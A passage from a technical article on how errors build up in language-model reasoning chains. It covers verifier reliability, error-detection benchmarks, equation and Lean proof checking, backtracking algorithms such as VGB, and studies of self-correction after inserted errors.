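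Learning to check steps without ever accepting a wrong one can take many more corrections, though. Suppose a learner has to pick the right verifier from a million candidates, and an expert corrects it after each mistake. It needs at most about 20 corrections if it is allowed both to accept wrong steps and to reject correct ones, but may need 999,999 if it must never accept a wrong step. In the example Balcan and colleagues use to prove this, allowing a single wrong acceptance reduces the total number of mistakes to one.

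Rejecting a correct step can also do harm. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that behaves well until the verifier rejects one of its correct steps, after which it often proposes a wrong step that it would otherwise almost never propose. A verifier trained only on records of a perfect verifier never encounters this situation, so it has to train on the chains that result from its own decisions, much as a reasoning model benefits from training on its own mistakes.

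The theorem makes strong assumptions. One of the candidate verifiers must be perfect, an expert must label steps during training, and a step counts as "right" only if it is correct and the problem can still be solved from there. Without the last condition, the verifier would accept true but useless steps, and a chain with enough of them would not solve the problem.

### How well models find errors

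BIG-Bench Mistake tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) compared several reasoning models with GPT-4, an older model without reasoning training.

| Task | GPT-4 | QwQ-32B | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17% | 67% | 74% | 89% |
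| Logical deduction | 41% | 67% | 78% | 83% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62% | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Sorting words | 35% | 53% | 51% | 64% |

The average rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 84% for o3, and the two open models, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b, reached 74% and 77%. Reasoning training seems to account for part of the difference. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 51% on word sorting, compared with 3% for the ordinary version, but the two were nearly equal on arithmetic and shuffled objects. Some reasoning models did poorly, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored below GPT-4 on logical deduction and word sorting.

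All these models are older than the best ones available in December 2026. Even so, a 64% score on word sorting is striking, because a short program can check the order of two words without error. Locating the first mistake is harder than rejecting a wrong step, so the scores aren't direct measurements of 1 − f. They also don't separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections.

ProcessBench does separate the two. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NCV*, used it to test models that had no reasoning training. They had Qwen2.5-32B read each olympiad solution eight times and took a vote of its answers. The model passed 96% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 25% of the wrong ones. When they split the solutions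 into small claims and had the model check each one, it located 56% of the errors but passed only 69% of the correct solutions.

The benchmark's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of these two percentages and weights them equally. The accepted-step formula is a better guide for a retry loop. If a solution has ten steps, a verifier that passes 69% of correct solutions accepts about 96% of correct steps. If every error the model failed to locate counts as a wrong acceptance, f is 44% for the claim-by-claim check and 75% for the vote. With a 5% error rate per step, a 100-step chain would then be flawless about 9% of the time with the claim-by-claim check and about 2% with the vote. Splitting solutions into claims helped less with some other models, and for Llama-3.3-70B it left the average F1 unchanged at 58%.

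Verifiers also got worse as the mathematics got harder. With a single reading, Qwen2.5-72B located 61% of the errors in school problems but only 34% in the most difficult set. Current models are probably much better at this, but the relevant measure for a long chain is how well the verifier does on problems the solver finds difficult.

A model can also misjudge a step because it assumes that earlier false lines are true. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, from 2025, tests a method that judges each step only from premises it has already verified. On very long artificial chains, its F1 score for detecting errors was 90.3%, an improvement of 27.6 points. Across four benchmarks, its F1 score was 72.1%, an improvement of 8.2 points. In the egg problem, such a method could reject 16 − 6 = 10 because the 6 was never established, even though the subtraction is correct.

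### Checking equations as the model writes them

Programs can check some steps much more accurately than a language model can. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that finds equations in a model's text as the model writes. When an equation is complete, the program evaluates both sides, substituting sample numbers for any variables. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so the model doesn't have to pause.

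If the two sides differ, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the equation and adds a line such as "Wait, the line above is not correct", along with the two values. It doesn't supply the right equation. Unlike in the simple retry loop, the wrong equation stays in the text, and the model continues from the added line. The program can intervene up to three times per problem.

In a test on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, the checker raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems it had solved in one to three of four ordinary attempts. This fits the arithmetic result that retries mainly help when a model already solves a problem some of the time.

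Depending on the model, the checker found a false equation in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it. Of those answers, 21% to 51% came out right when the checker intervened. These recovery rates overstate how often the feedback helped, because each model solved the problems afresh and would have got some right on a second attempt anyway. A better estimate of the effect is the rise in accuracy on answers with a flagged equation, which was 6 to 10 percentage points.

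The rule also flagged many correct answers. It flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers, but the model got only about 38% of problems wrong without help, and the rule missed some of those, so about half of the flagged answers must have been right. The model may have corrected some of the flagged equations itself, and the checker may have rejected others that were true under the problem's assumptions.

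The checker's main weakness is coverage. It skips definitions and prose, and examines each equation without reference to the question. Elimelech and colleagues point out that it can't detect a misreading, a bad strategy or a valid calculation from a false premise. f may be very low for the equations it can evaluate, but it is much higher over all the errors in a chain.

To check more kinds of steps, a model can translate each step into a formal language for a logic solver to test, but the translation can introduce new errors. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that solvers disproved 39.3% of steps in chains with right answers and 52.4% in chains with wrong ones. Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in only 24 of 154 right answers to hard physics problems. The models and problems were different, but faulty translations probably explain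 a good part of the 39.3%.

Even noisy checks can help a model that has learned to use them. Cao and colleagues trained one version of a model to reason in ordinary language and another to mix formal checks into its reasoning. On samples of 500 problems, the second version solved more than the first in logic (291 vs. 219), mathematics (243 vs. 163) and general problems (213 vs. 166).

### Proof checkers

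A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to the ideal verifier. The whole argument must be written in its formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Unless the kernel has a bug, f is zero, so the error rate among accepted steps is zero for any ε below 100%, however long the proof is, though longer proofs are harder to find.

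This guarantee applies to the formal statement. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a person still has to read the statement and judge whether it matches the conjecture in the title. A mismatch produces "a theorem that is true and off target" without causing the proof to fail.

The risk is greater when a model writes the statements as well as the proofs. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a verifier that handled all 42 test cases correctly but was of little use in practice when a model gave it the wrong subproblems to check. Yin also distinguishes correctness from completeness. Substituting x = 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution, but the check passes even if the model has missed −2. A formal proof can rule out missing solutions if the statement requires all of them.

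### Long proofs in 2026

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. The exponent describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n, so the result means that this number grows roughly as n^2.25 for the best possible method. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that decades of work had lowered the known upper limit to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

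The manuscript has 111 pages. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which has 257,771 lines in 592 files. Two separately written kernels accepted the proof, so a bug in one kernel is unlikely to have let an error through. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no gaps.

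Without checks, a text of that length would need an error rate of about one in 2.4 million lines to have a 90% chance of being error-free. GPT-5 made about one fatal error in 10,000 steps on the much simpler running-total task, though lines of Lean aren't equivalent to steps in a chain of thought. The finished proof shows that AI systems can produce very long arguments without error when a verifier with f near zero checks their attempts, but it doesn't show how many attempts were rejected.

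People and machines have checked different parts of this work:

| Result | Checked by machine | Checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| The exponent is at most 9/4 | Yes, in Lean | Yes, several mathematicians re-proved it |
| The exponent is at least 9/4 | Yes, in Lean | No specialist assessment by November 30 |
| A lower limit on the operations needed for each matrix size, with division allowed | No | No specialist assessment by November 30 |

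The first result had been out since October, so mathematicians had time to work through it. According to Maier, Rafael Pass found an independent constructive proof, and Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam showed that the same limit holds in every field, meaning any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) also explains the method for other researchers. This kind of checking shows that people understand the argument, which a kernel's acceptance doesn't.

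In the third row of the table, the formal statement is narrower than the manuscript's claim. The Lean version allows addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division, and it omits the manuscript's lower limit on the number of multiplications and divisions for each matrix size. Leaving out division makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite fields, one can remove divisions without changing it.

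Go Check Yourself also tested whether one of the formal results was only trivially true. The proof includes a lower limit on the size of networks that determine whether a list contains duplicates, and this limit would hold trivially if no such network existed. The auditors ruled this out by extending the limit to ordinary logic circuits and then constructing a working circuit for every list length from one upward. They also planted two false claims to confirm that their checks would reject them.

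Most of OpenAI's recent mathematics has less protection than this. On October 6, the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a formal proof. Three out of 722 is a low share, but it counts only errors that were found in the first day and were serious enough for withdrawal.

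OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because of one wrong sign. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

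## Going back and trying again

In the loop that checks each step once, an accepted error is permanent, so longer chains need more accurate steps. If the system can return to steps it has already accepted, and the verifier meets certain conditions, the required accuracy no longer rises with the length of the chain.

### Deletion and retraction

Backtracking takes two forms. In deletion, an outside program cuts the text back to an earlier point and the model continues from there. In retraction, the model writes something like "wait, that is wrong" and continues with the error still in the text. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, count four kinds of retraction as backtracking: withdrawing a tentative conclusion, revisiting an assumption, redoing a derivation and switching to a different approach.

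Retraction keeps the failed attempt in context, so the model can use the result. A model that has tried 5 and 5 and found a product of 25 can avoid trying them again. But the failed attempt takes up context and can lead to more errors, as the self-conditioning experiments showed. Deletion avoids both problems, but it also removes the result, so the model may make the same mistake again.

### Why modest reliability can be enough

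Suppose we count the moves needed to turn the current chain into a correct solution, where each move adds or deletes one step. Adding a correct step to a correct chain lowers the count by one, and so does deleting a wrong step. Adding a step to a chain that already contains an error raises the count by one, because that step will also have to be deleted.

If each move is in the right direction with probability 0.7, whatever happened before, the distance shrinks by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per move on average. From a distance of N steps, the expected number of moves is

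N / (0.7 − 0.3) = 2.5N.

| Chance that a move is in the right direction | Average moves for 100 steps | Average moves for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 125 | 1,250 |
| 70% | 250 | 2,500 |
| 60% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 51% | 5,000 | 50,000 |

A longer chain needs more moves, but the share of moves that must be in the right direction has the same 50% threshold at any length. If only 40% are in the right direction and wrong branches can go on forever, the chance of ever finishing a 100-step chain is about 2 in 10¹⁸.

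The verifier from the previous section is accurate enough to make backtracking work. It accepts 30% of wrong steps and 95% of right ones, and the model gets 5% of steps wrong. Suppose the verifier now checks the whole chain before each new step, with the same error rates, and the last step is deleted if it rejects the chain. When the chain is correct, the verifier accepts it and the model adds another correct step 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). When the chain contains an error, the last step is deleted 70% of the time. Reaching 100 steps then takes about 130 moves on average, counting both additions and deletions. If the run stops as soon as it reaches 100 steps, the final chain contains an error about 7.5% of the time, mostly because of mistakes near the end. The accept-once loop took about 109 attempts, but 81% of its runs contained an error. The 7.5% error rate hardly changes for longer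 chains, and further checks at the end would reduce it.

This calculation assumes that a wrong chain keeps looking wrong, so it doesn't apply to a verifier that examines only the latest step.

### Searching with unreliable comparisons

*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) gives the classical version of this argument. It studies binary search, which finds a number's place in a sorted list by comparing it with the middle entry, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. A list of a million entries takes about 20 comparisons. If each comparison is wrong with some fixed probability below one half, one could repeat every comparison and take the majority, but each comparison would need more repeats as the number of comparisons grew.

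Their algorithm goes back instead. At each step, it first compares the number with both ends of the interval that should contain it. If the number seems to lie outside, the algorithm returns to the previous, larger interval. Otherwise it compares the number with the middle entry and moves to one of the halves. Repeating each comparison a fixed number of times makes each move correct with probability at least 2/3, so a search through 20 levels takes about 60 moves on average.

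The algorithm also has to avoid stopping just after a false alarm has moved it off the right interval. Feige and colleagues therefore attach a long chain of copies to each of the smallest intervals. The search moves one copy deeper after each successful check and one copy back after each failed one, so a few false alarms at the end don't change the answer. For a list of n entries and a permitted failure probability δ, the total number of moves is proportional to log(n/δ).

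Some problems don't allow this saving. To find out whether a list of n bits contains an odd number of 1s, any reliable method needs a number of readings proportional to n log(n/δ), so it has to reread each bit more often as the list gets longer. Nothing later in the count contradicts a misread bit, and the same is true of an error in a running total, whereas a wrong turn in a search soon leads to a contradiction. Backtracking should therefore help most on problems where mistakes have visible consequences.

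### Verdicts that never change

Feige and colleagues assume that errors are independent, so checking the same interval again gives new information. A verifier that always misses the same errors gives no new information when it checks again. Suppose it always accepts the same 30% of wrong steps, and also accepts whatever the model builds on them. The walk then never goes back past such a step, and the chance of a correct 100-step chain returns to 19%.

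*Searching a Tree with Permanently Noisy Advice* (Boczkowski, Korman and Rodeh, 2016) calculates how much harm permanent errors do when they are scattered at random. A searcher looks for a treasure in a tree where each node has a pointer to one of its neighbours as advice on which way to go. With probability q, a node is faulty and its pointer is random, and asking again gives the same answer. If the treasure lies along one of n spokes from a hub and the hub's pointer is faulty, the searcher has to try about half the spokes. If the pointer were instead chosen anew each time, a few questions at the hub would reveal the right spoke.

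In deep trees, an efficient search is possible only if q is below roughly 1/√Δ, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours a node has. Above this threshold, every method takes a time that grows exponentially with the depth of the treasure. With 100 neighbours per node, the threshold is about 10%, or about 1% if an adversary decides where the faulty pointers point. By comparing the advice at different nodes, a searcher can tolerate permanent errors if they are rare enough, but far fewer than it could with fresh advice.

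*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of language-model search where an algorithm can restart the model from any earlier state. The paper proves that an algorithm that knows exactly how far each state is from the goal never needs to undo more than the latest step. The accept-once loop is therefore already the best method when the verifier is perfect, and the reason to revisit older steps is that verdicts can be wrong. An efficient algorithm still exists if the distance estimates contain independent noise at each query, but estimates within a small percentage of the truth aren't enough if an adversary fixes the errors in advance.

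A version of the algorithm solved 81% of problems in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, compared with 74% for tree of thoughts, and used about 20% fewer tokens. However, the 81% counts the better of two runs.

### VGB

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to text generation with an algorithm called VGB. VGB treats writing as a walk on a tree of partial answers. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds a token or a block of tokens, and the leaves are complete answers of length H. A trained verifier assigns each partial answer a value. When answers are graded only as acceptable or not, this value estimates the chance that the language model will complete the partial answer acceptably.

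At each move, the algorithm stays where it is with probability one half, which ensures that the walk settles into a stable pattern. Otherwise it picks a neighbour at random, using these weights:

- for going back one token, the value of the current partial answer;
- for adding a particular token, the model's probability for that token times the value of the longer answer.

Suppose the current estimate is 0.6. If all the estimates are correct, the weights for the next tokens also add up to 0.6, so the walk is equally likely to go forward or back. If 0.6 was too high and the next tokens' weights add up to only 0.2, the walk goes back with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Each estimate stays the same on every visit, so the new information comes from comparing it with the estimates further along.

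VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They wanted to draw random solutions to a problem, such as satisfying a logical formula, using only rough estimates of how many solutions lie down each branch. Earlier methods moved only forward, so the errors in these estimates multiplied. Their walk avoided this by also going back. VGB uses the verifier's values in place of the estimated counts.

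Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors build up without backtracking. In one example, a model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. The verifier is perfect except that it overrates partial strings ending in a. If it overrates them by 10%, a method that never backtracks chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, the bias is hard to see. Over 10,000 letters, the average string has about 238 too many a's, nearly five standard deviations. Every string is still acceptable, but the mix of strings is wrong.

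In the other example, the verifier's verdict arrives one token late. A method that only moves forward then gets no guidance, because the value is the same for every possible next token. A walk that can go back can still use the late verdict to undo a bad choice.

The main theorem assumes an exact check of complete answers and value estimates that are within a constant factor of the truth at every partial answer. Under these assumptions, VGB's complete answers follow the intended distribution as closely as desired after a number of moves that grows roughly as H². The walk often stops at an incomplete answer, so the algorithm as stated needs about H³ moves in total, but a known modification reduces this to about H². Quadratic growth makes sense because a walk with no preferred direction takes about H² moves to cover a distance of H. This is far better than exponential growth, but the number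 of moves still grows much faster than N, since a chain ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many.

The theorem also requires the verifier to give a value of exactly zero to any partial answer with no chance of success, so it excludes a verifier that confidently approves a hopeless line of reasoning. Another theorem requires the verifier to be accurate only on average and doesn't need an exact final check, but its guarantee is weaker. Most good answers keep a reasonable share of their intended probability, and the number of moves grows roughly as H⁵.

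The experiments were small, and none involved long reasoning. On the three-letter task, VGB stayed closer to the intended distribution than the forward-only method, and its advantage grew with length. VGB also found acceptable answers faster on a task where the verifier learned to judge some positions much better than others. When a 0.5-billion-parameter language model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the intended range of lengths better than the forward-only method, but the two did about equally well on variety. Most of these gains required extra computation.

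*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the method to models that fill in blanks in any order. The algorithm goes back by blanking out a token anywhere in the text, so it can remove an early mistake without deleting everything after it.

### Deleting eight symbols

In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets to test how far back a system should go. In a valid string, every bracket closes in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" isn't. They trained a small model on strings of 32 mostly round brackets, then asked it to complete prompts of 25 to 31 mostly square ones. It succeeded about 94% of the time.

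They then collected 441 failures and cut each string just before its first wrong bracket. From these points, the model completed only 33.1% of strings correctly. Deleting a few more brackets before continuing made a large difference:

| Brackets deleted | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

The text before each cut was still valid, so an error check would not have removed any of it. Yet the model usually failed when it continued from that point, though it could still have succeeded. This is a reason to judge partial answers by how likely they are to lead to a correct final answer, as well as by whether they are correct so far.

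Deleting part of the prompt may also explain the 79%. The prompts had at least 25 brackets and the cut strings at most 31, so deleting eight brackets always removed some of the prompt. The model could then replace some of the unfamiliar text with its own. A system that answers a user's question can't delete the question, so it may gain less from going back over its own steps.

In the next experiment, a simple trained verifier determined when to go back. Accuracy from the same difficult points reached 92.1% with up to four deletions of six brackets each. On 10,000 new prompts, allowing up to four deletions of four brackets each reduced errors from 462 to 200 under ordinary sampling, and from 240 to 179 when sampling already avoided the model's least likely choices.

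The improvement was smaller on a more practical task. When CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote test cases for a Python function, backtracking raised the share of distinct correct cases from 66.0% to 71.4%. With a perfect verifier, the share was still only 71.9%. Deleting ten tokens at a time instead of four lowered the share to 62.2%, possibly because the model had more text to rewrite and so more chances to make new mistakes.

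### Does learned backtracking pay for its tokens?

Reasoning models mostly backtrack by retraction, and every abandoned attempt uses tokens that could have gone into an independent attempt. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared backtracking with independent attempts at equal computation. They trained some small models on records of a systematic search, including its dead ends, and others only on correct solutions. The second group made many independent attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

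Backtracking did worse than independent attempts on CountDown, in which a player combines four numbers to reach a target, but better on hard Sudoku puzzles. Qin and colleagues attribute this largely to the number of steps in a solution. A CountDown solution takes three operations, while these Sudoku puzzles have about 60 empty cells. The result fits the theory, since the chance that an independent attempt gets every step right falls quickly as the number of steps grows.

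Part of the loss on CountDown came from the training data. The models copied an inefficient search and wrote out steps they could have done internally. When the researchers left one step out of the written search, the backtracking model did about as well as the model without backtracking. Reinforcement learning helped more, raising the backtracking model's score to nearly 70%, although the search it had learned from solved only 57% of problems. The model without backtracking got much better at single attempts, but its attempts became more alike, so extra ones helped less. In the main comparisons, the models had only 17 million to 38 million parameters and each learned a single game, so the results are better evidence about the mechanism than about current reasoning models.

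Larger models also struggle to use failed attempts. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same question repeatedly, either independently or with earlier answers in view. For the same number of answers, independent attempts did better in mathematics and coding. The comparison somewhat favours independent attempts, because the models reasoned for longer when they couldn't see an earlier answer.

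The main reason sequential answers did worse than independent ones seems to be that models explored less when they could see an earlier answer. In one example, Qwen3-14B repeated a faulty argument and its answer, 147, when the correct answer was 735. Longer input wasn't the cause, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at about 63%. Choosing among the sequential answers in the same way as among the independent ones didn't close the gap either. Asking models to look for problems in their previous answer did no better than writing "Please re-answer", and sometimes lowered accuracy.

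Better feedback helped. When Gu and colleagues showed the models which tests their code had failed, including tests that are normally hidden, sequential attempts caught up with independent ones for two of the three models. Here too, returning to a solution is more useful when new information shows what is wrong with it.

Retractions also come at different times in correct and wrong chains. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi examined 6,000 chains that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 competition problems. On the 2024 problems, the first substantial retraction typically came after about 2,000 words in correct chains and 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of the chain, such retractions made up 4% to 5% of lines in correct chains and 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Late retractions in wrong chains also tended to cluster, as they might in a walk with no tendency towards the solution. But hard problems probably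 cause both wrong answers and repeated retractions, so stopping the retractions wouldn't necessarily make the answers right.

Models don't always backtrack where it would help. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), models trained on a mixture of direct and backtracking solutions backtracked too much on factual questions, where backtracking lowered accuracy, and too little on arithmetic with altered rules, where it raised accuracy. Whether they backtracked often depended on irrelevant wording, and forcing a different first word, such as "Let" or "To", could change the whole style of reasoning.

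Some models can also change an answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal states and found that they switched from one settled answer to another on 32% of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest, although only 52% of the switches led to the correct answer.

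Models that can go back don't always use that ability well. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), models solved spatial puzzles one move at a time, with or without the ability to undo moves. Several weaker models undid moves often and solved more puzzles than they did without the option. The two strongest, GPT-OSS 120B and OLMo 3.1 32B, were less accurate with the option, but they rarely used it, so the change in task format probably did more harm than the backtracking.

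## Do models repair their own mistakes within one chain?

Most reasoning models have no outside program to signal when to go back, so a mistake is permanent unless the model corrects it later in the same chain. LeCun's formula assumes that models never make such corrections.

### Gains and losses from a second look

A model that reviews its work can fix wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Let A be the share of answers that are right before the review, c the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

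(1 − A)c − As.

If a model is 80% accurate before a review, fixing 10% of its wrong answers gains 2 percentage points and spoiling 3% of its right ones loses 2.4, so accuracy falls by 0.4 points. A review raises accuracy only if c/s is greater than A/(1 − A), where A is the accuracy before the review, c is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and s is the share of right answers it spoils. This condition gets harder to meet as the model improves, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

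| Accuracy before the review | Share of right answers it can spoil and still break even, if it fixes 10% of wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Reviewing again doesn't change this. Each round is one step of the two-state model, with s as the error rate and c as the recovery rate, so accuracy moves towards c/(c + s). With c = 10% and s = 3%, this limit is 77%, whatever the starting accuracy.

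### Asking a model to check its answer

Early work on self-correction used three prompts, which asked a model to answer a question, criticise its answer and then write a better one. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 test of this method by Huang and colleagues. Models often did worse afterwards if the request for criticism contained no helpful information, and they often changed right answers to wrong ones.

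Later studies examined why models fail to correct themselves. According to Tsui's summary in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tyen and colleagues attributed the failure to models' poor ability to locate errors, while Kamoi and colleagues (2024) attributed it to their poor ability to detect that an error exists. Tyen and colleagues also found that models could fix errors if someone told them where to look.

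More recent tests of prompted review on small models are consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, had three models criticise and revise their own answers on eight tests. Average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 38.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.7% to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, but barely changed for Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell most where it had started highest. It dropped from 84% to 58% on ARC, a set of school science questions, but rose from 34% to 35% on the much harder GPQA.

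Li (2026) argues in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right. When Li asked it to check its 30 wrong answers, it fixed 5 of them, or 17%. GPT-3.5 got 66% right and fixed 45 of 168 wrong answers (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and fixed 43 of 148 (29%). According to Li, this is because a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper, and are more often misreadings or bad logic than slips in arithmetic.

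The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models labelled the types of their own errors. The percentages reported for DeepSeek can't come from all 30 of its errors, though they would fit a sample of nine. All three models are old and had no reasoning training.

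Li tested reviews only on wrong answers, so the share of right answers that a review would spoil (s) is unknown. If DeepSeek had also reviewed its 470 right answers, changing 5 of them (about 1%) to wrong ones would have cancelled the gain. GPT-3.5 could have spoiled nearly 14% of its right answers and still broken even. So even if all three models were equally good at reviewing, it would have been least worthwhile for the strongest.

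### Training for correction

Researchers then began to train models to correct themselves instead of only asking them to. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, which applies reinforcement learning to conversations in which the model makes a second attempt. Von Recum and colleagues report that this improved results on reasoning tasks. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 learned to re-examine its steps while still writing the chain, without a separate request for a review. DeepSeek then passed this behaviour on to models as small as 1.5 billion parameters by training them on the larger model's output.

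Training can also reward the parts of self-correction separately. Han and colleagues trained models to write an answer, judge it and revise it only if the judgement was negative. Following the accounting above, they rewarded a revision most for fixing a wrong answer and penalized it most for spoiling a right one. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.0% with this method and 46.7% with the usual combination of imitation and reinforcement learning. The gain is small, but the method also shortened the output by up to half.

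### What happens after an inserted error

Natural errors are hard to study because nobody knows in advance where a model will go wrong. Most researchers therefore insert an error and watch what the model does next.

*Fragile Thoughts* gave 13 models altered partial solutions to school mathematics problems, using 100 problems for each type of alteration. Changing the result of one equation lowered accuracy by 18 points on average, but the drop varied greatly with model size. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39% and Ministral 3B from 80% to 22%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as before. Accuracy fell by only 3 points when the correct equation stayed in the text and was followed by a false one, with a note that the problem's author believed it. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from losing the correct value, which the model has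 to work out again.

These partial solutions came with the question, so the models could treat them as someone else's work. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that "the partial solution had a typo". Silver and colleagues created more natural conditions by having each model write the first 100 tokens of its own solution. Another model then altered a number, an operation or a key phrase, and the original model continued from the altered text. For comparison, each model also continued from an altered version of another model's opening.

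| Model | GSM8K score with no error | With an error in its own opening | With an error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 89% | 87% |
| QwQ-32B Preview | 95% | 66% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 42% | 39% |
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% | 9% |

Only the top two models had been trained for reasoning. The others still sometimes recovered from errors, with remarks such as "Wait a minute, let me double-check that", which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens an ability that large models already have. QwQ's ability to recover depended on the style of the text it was continuing. It questioned itself as usual when continuing its own text, but often failed to do so after an opening in another model's style. Silver and colleagues caution that the errors in their test may be artificially easy to spot, because the model being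 tested would probably not have made them.

### Nine models and 2.9 million chains

Von Recum and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, testing nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They interrupted each model's own correct chain at one of five points and made one of seven changes. Three were meant to mislead the model: a wrong step, a false mathematical claim and the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other two, a correct step by another model and a paraphrase of the chain so far, were harmless. The model then continued each altered chain eight times, producing 2.9 million continuations in mathematics, science and logic.

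In most cases, models still answered nearly all problems correctly in at least five of the eight continuations. Recovery was weaker in the smallest model and after early changes. Models also recovered after several successive wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of their own reasoning. After five wrong steps in logic problems, QwQ-32B still answered correctly 99% of the time, compared with 85% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 46% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

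The model that continues a chain matters much more than the one that began it. When QwQ-32B took over altered chains from the smallest model, it solved 97% of the problems. When the smallest model took over QwQ's chains, it solved 67%, about the same as with its own.

Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", seem to help models recover. They normally appear in about 15% of sentences. The share jumped after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. The exception was the paraphrase, which was meant to keep the content the same but removed most of the doubt from the earlier text. The models then continued in the same confident style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change.

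A wrong step made the rest of the chain 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models. An irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled the length in six models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step from another model, so error repair can't explain its extra text.

The experiment makes recovery look easier than it would normally be, because it included only problems that every model had already solved and because at least some of the "wrong" steps were correct. In the paper's example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the number. The supposedly wrong step equates 500 plus the number with 12 less than nine times the number, which is what the problem states.

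### Silent recoveries and copied results

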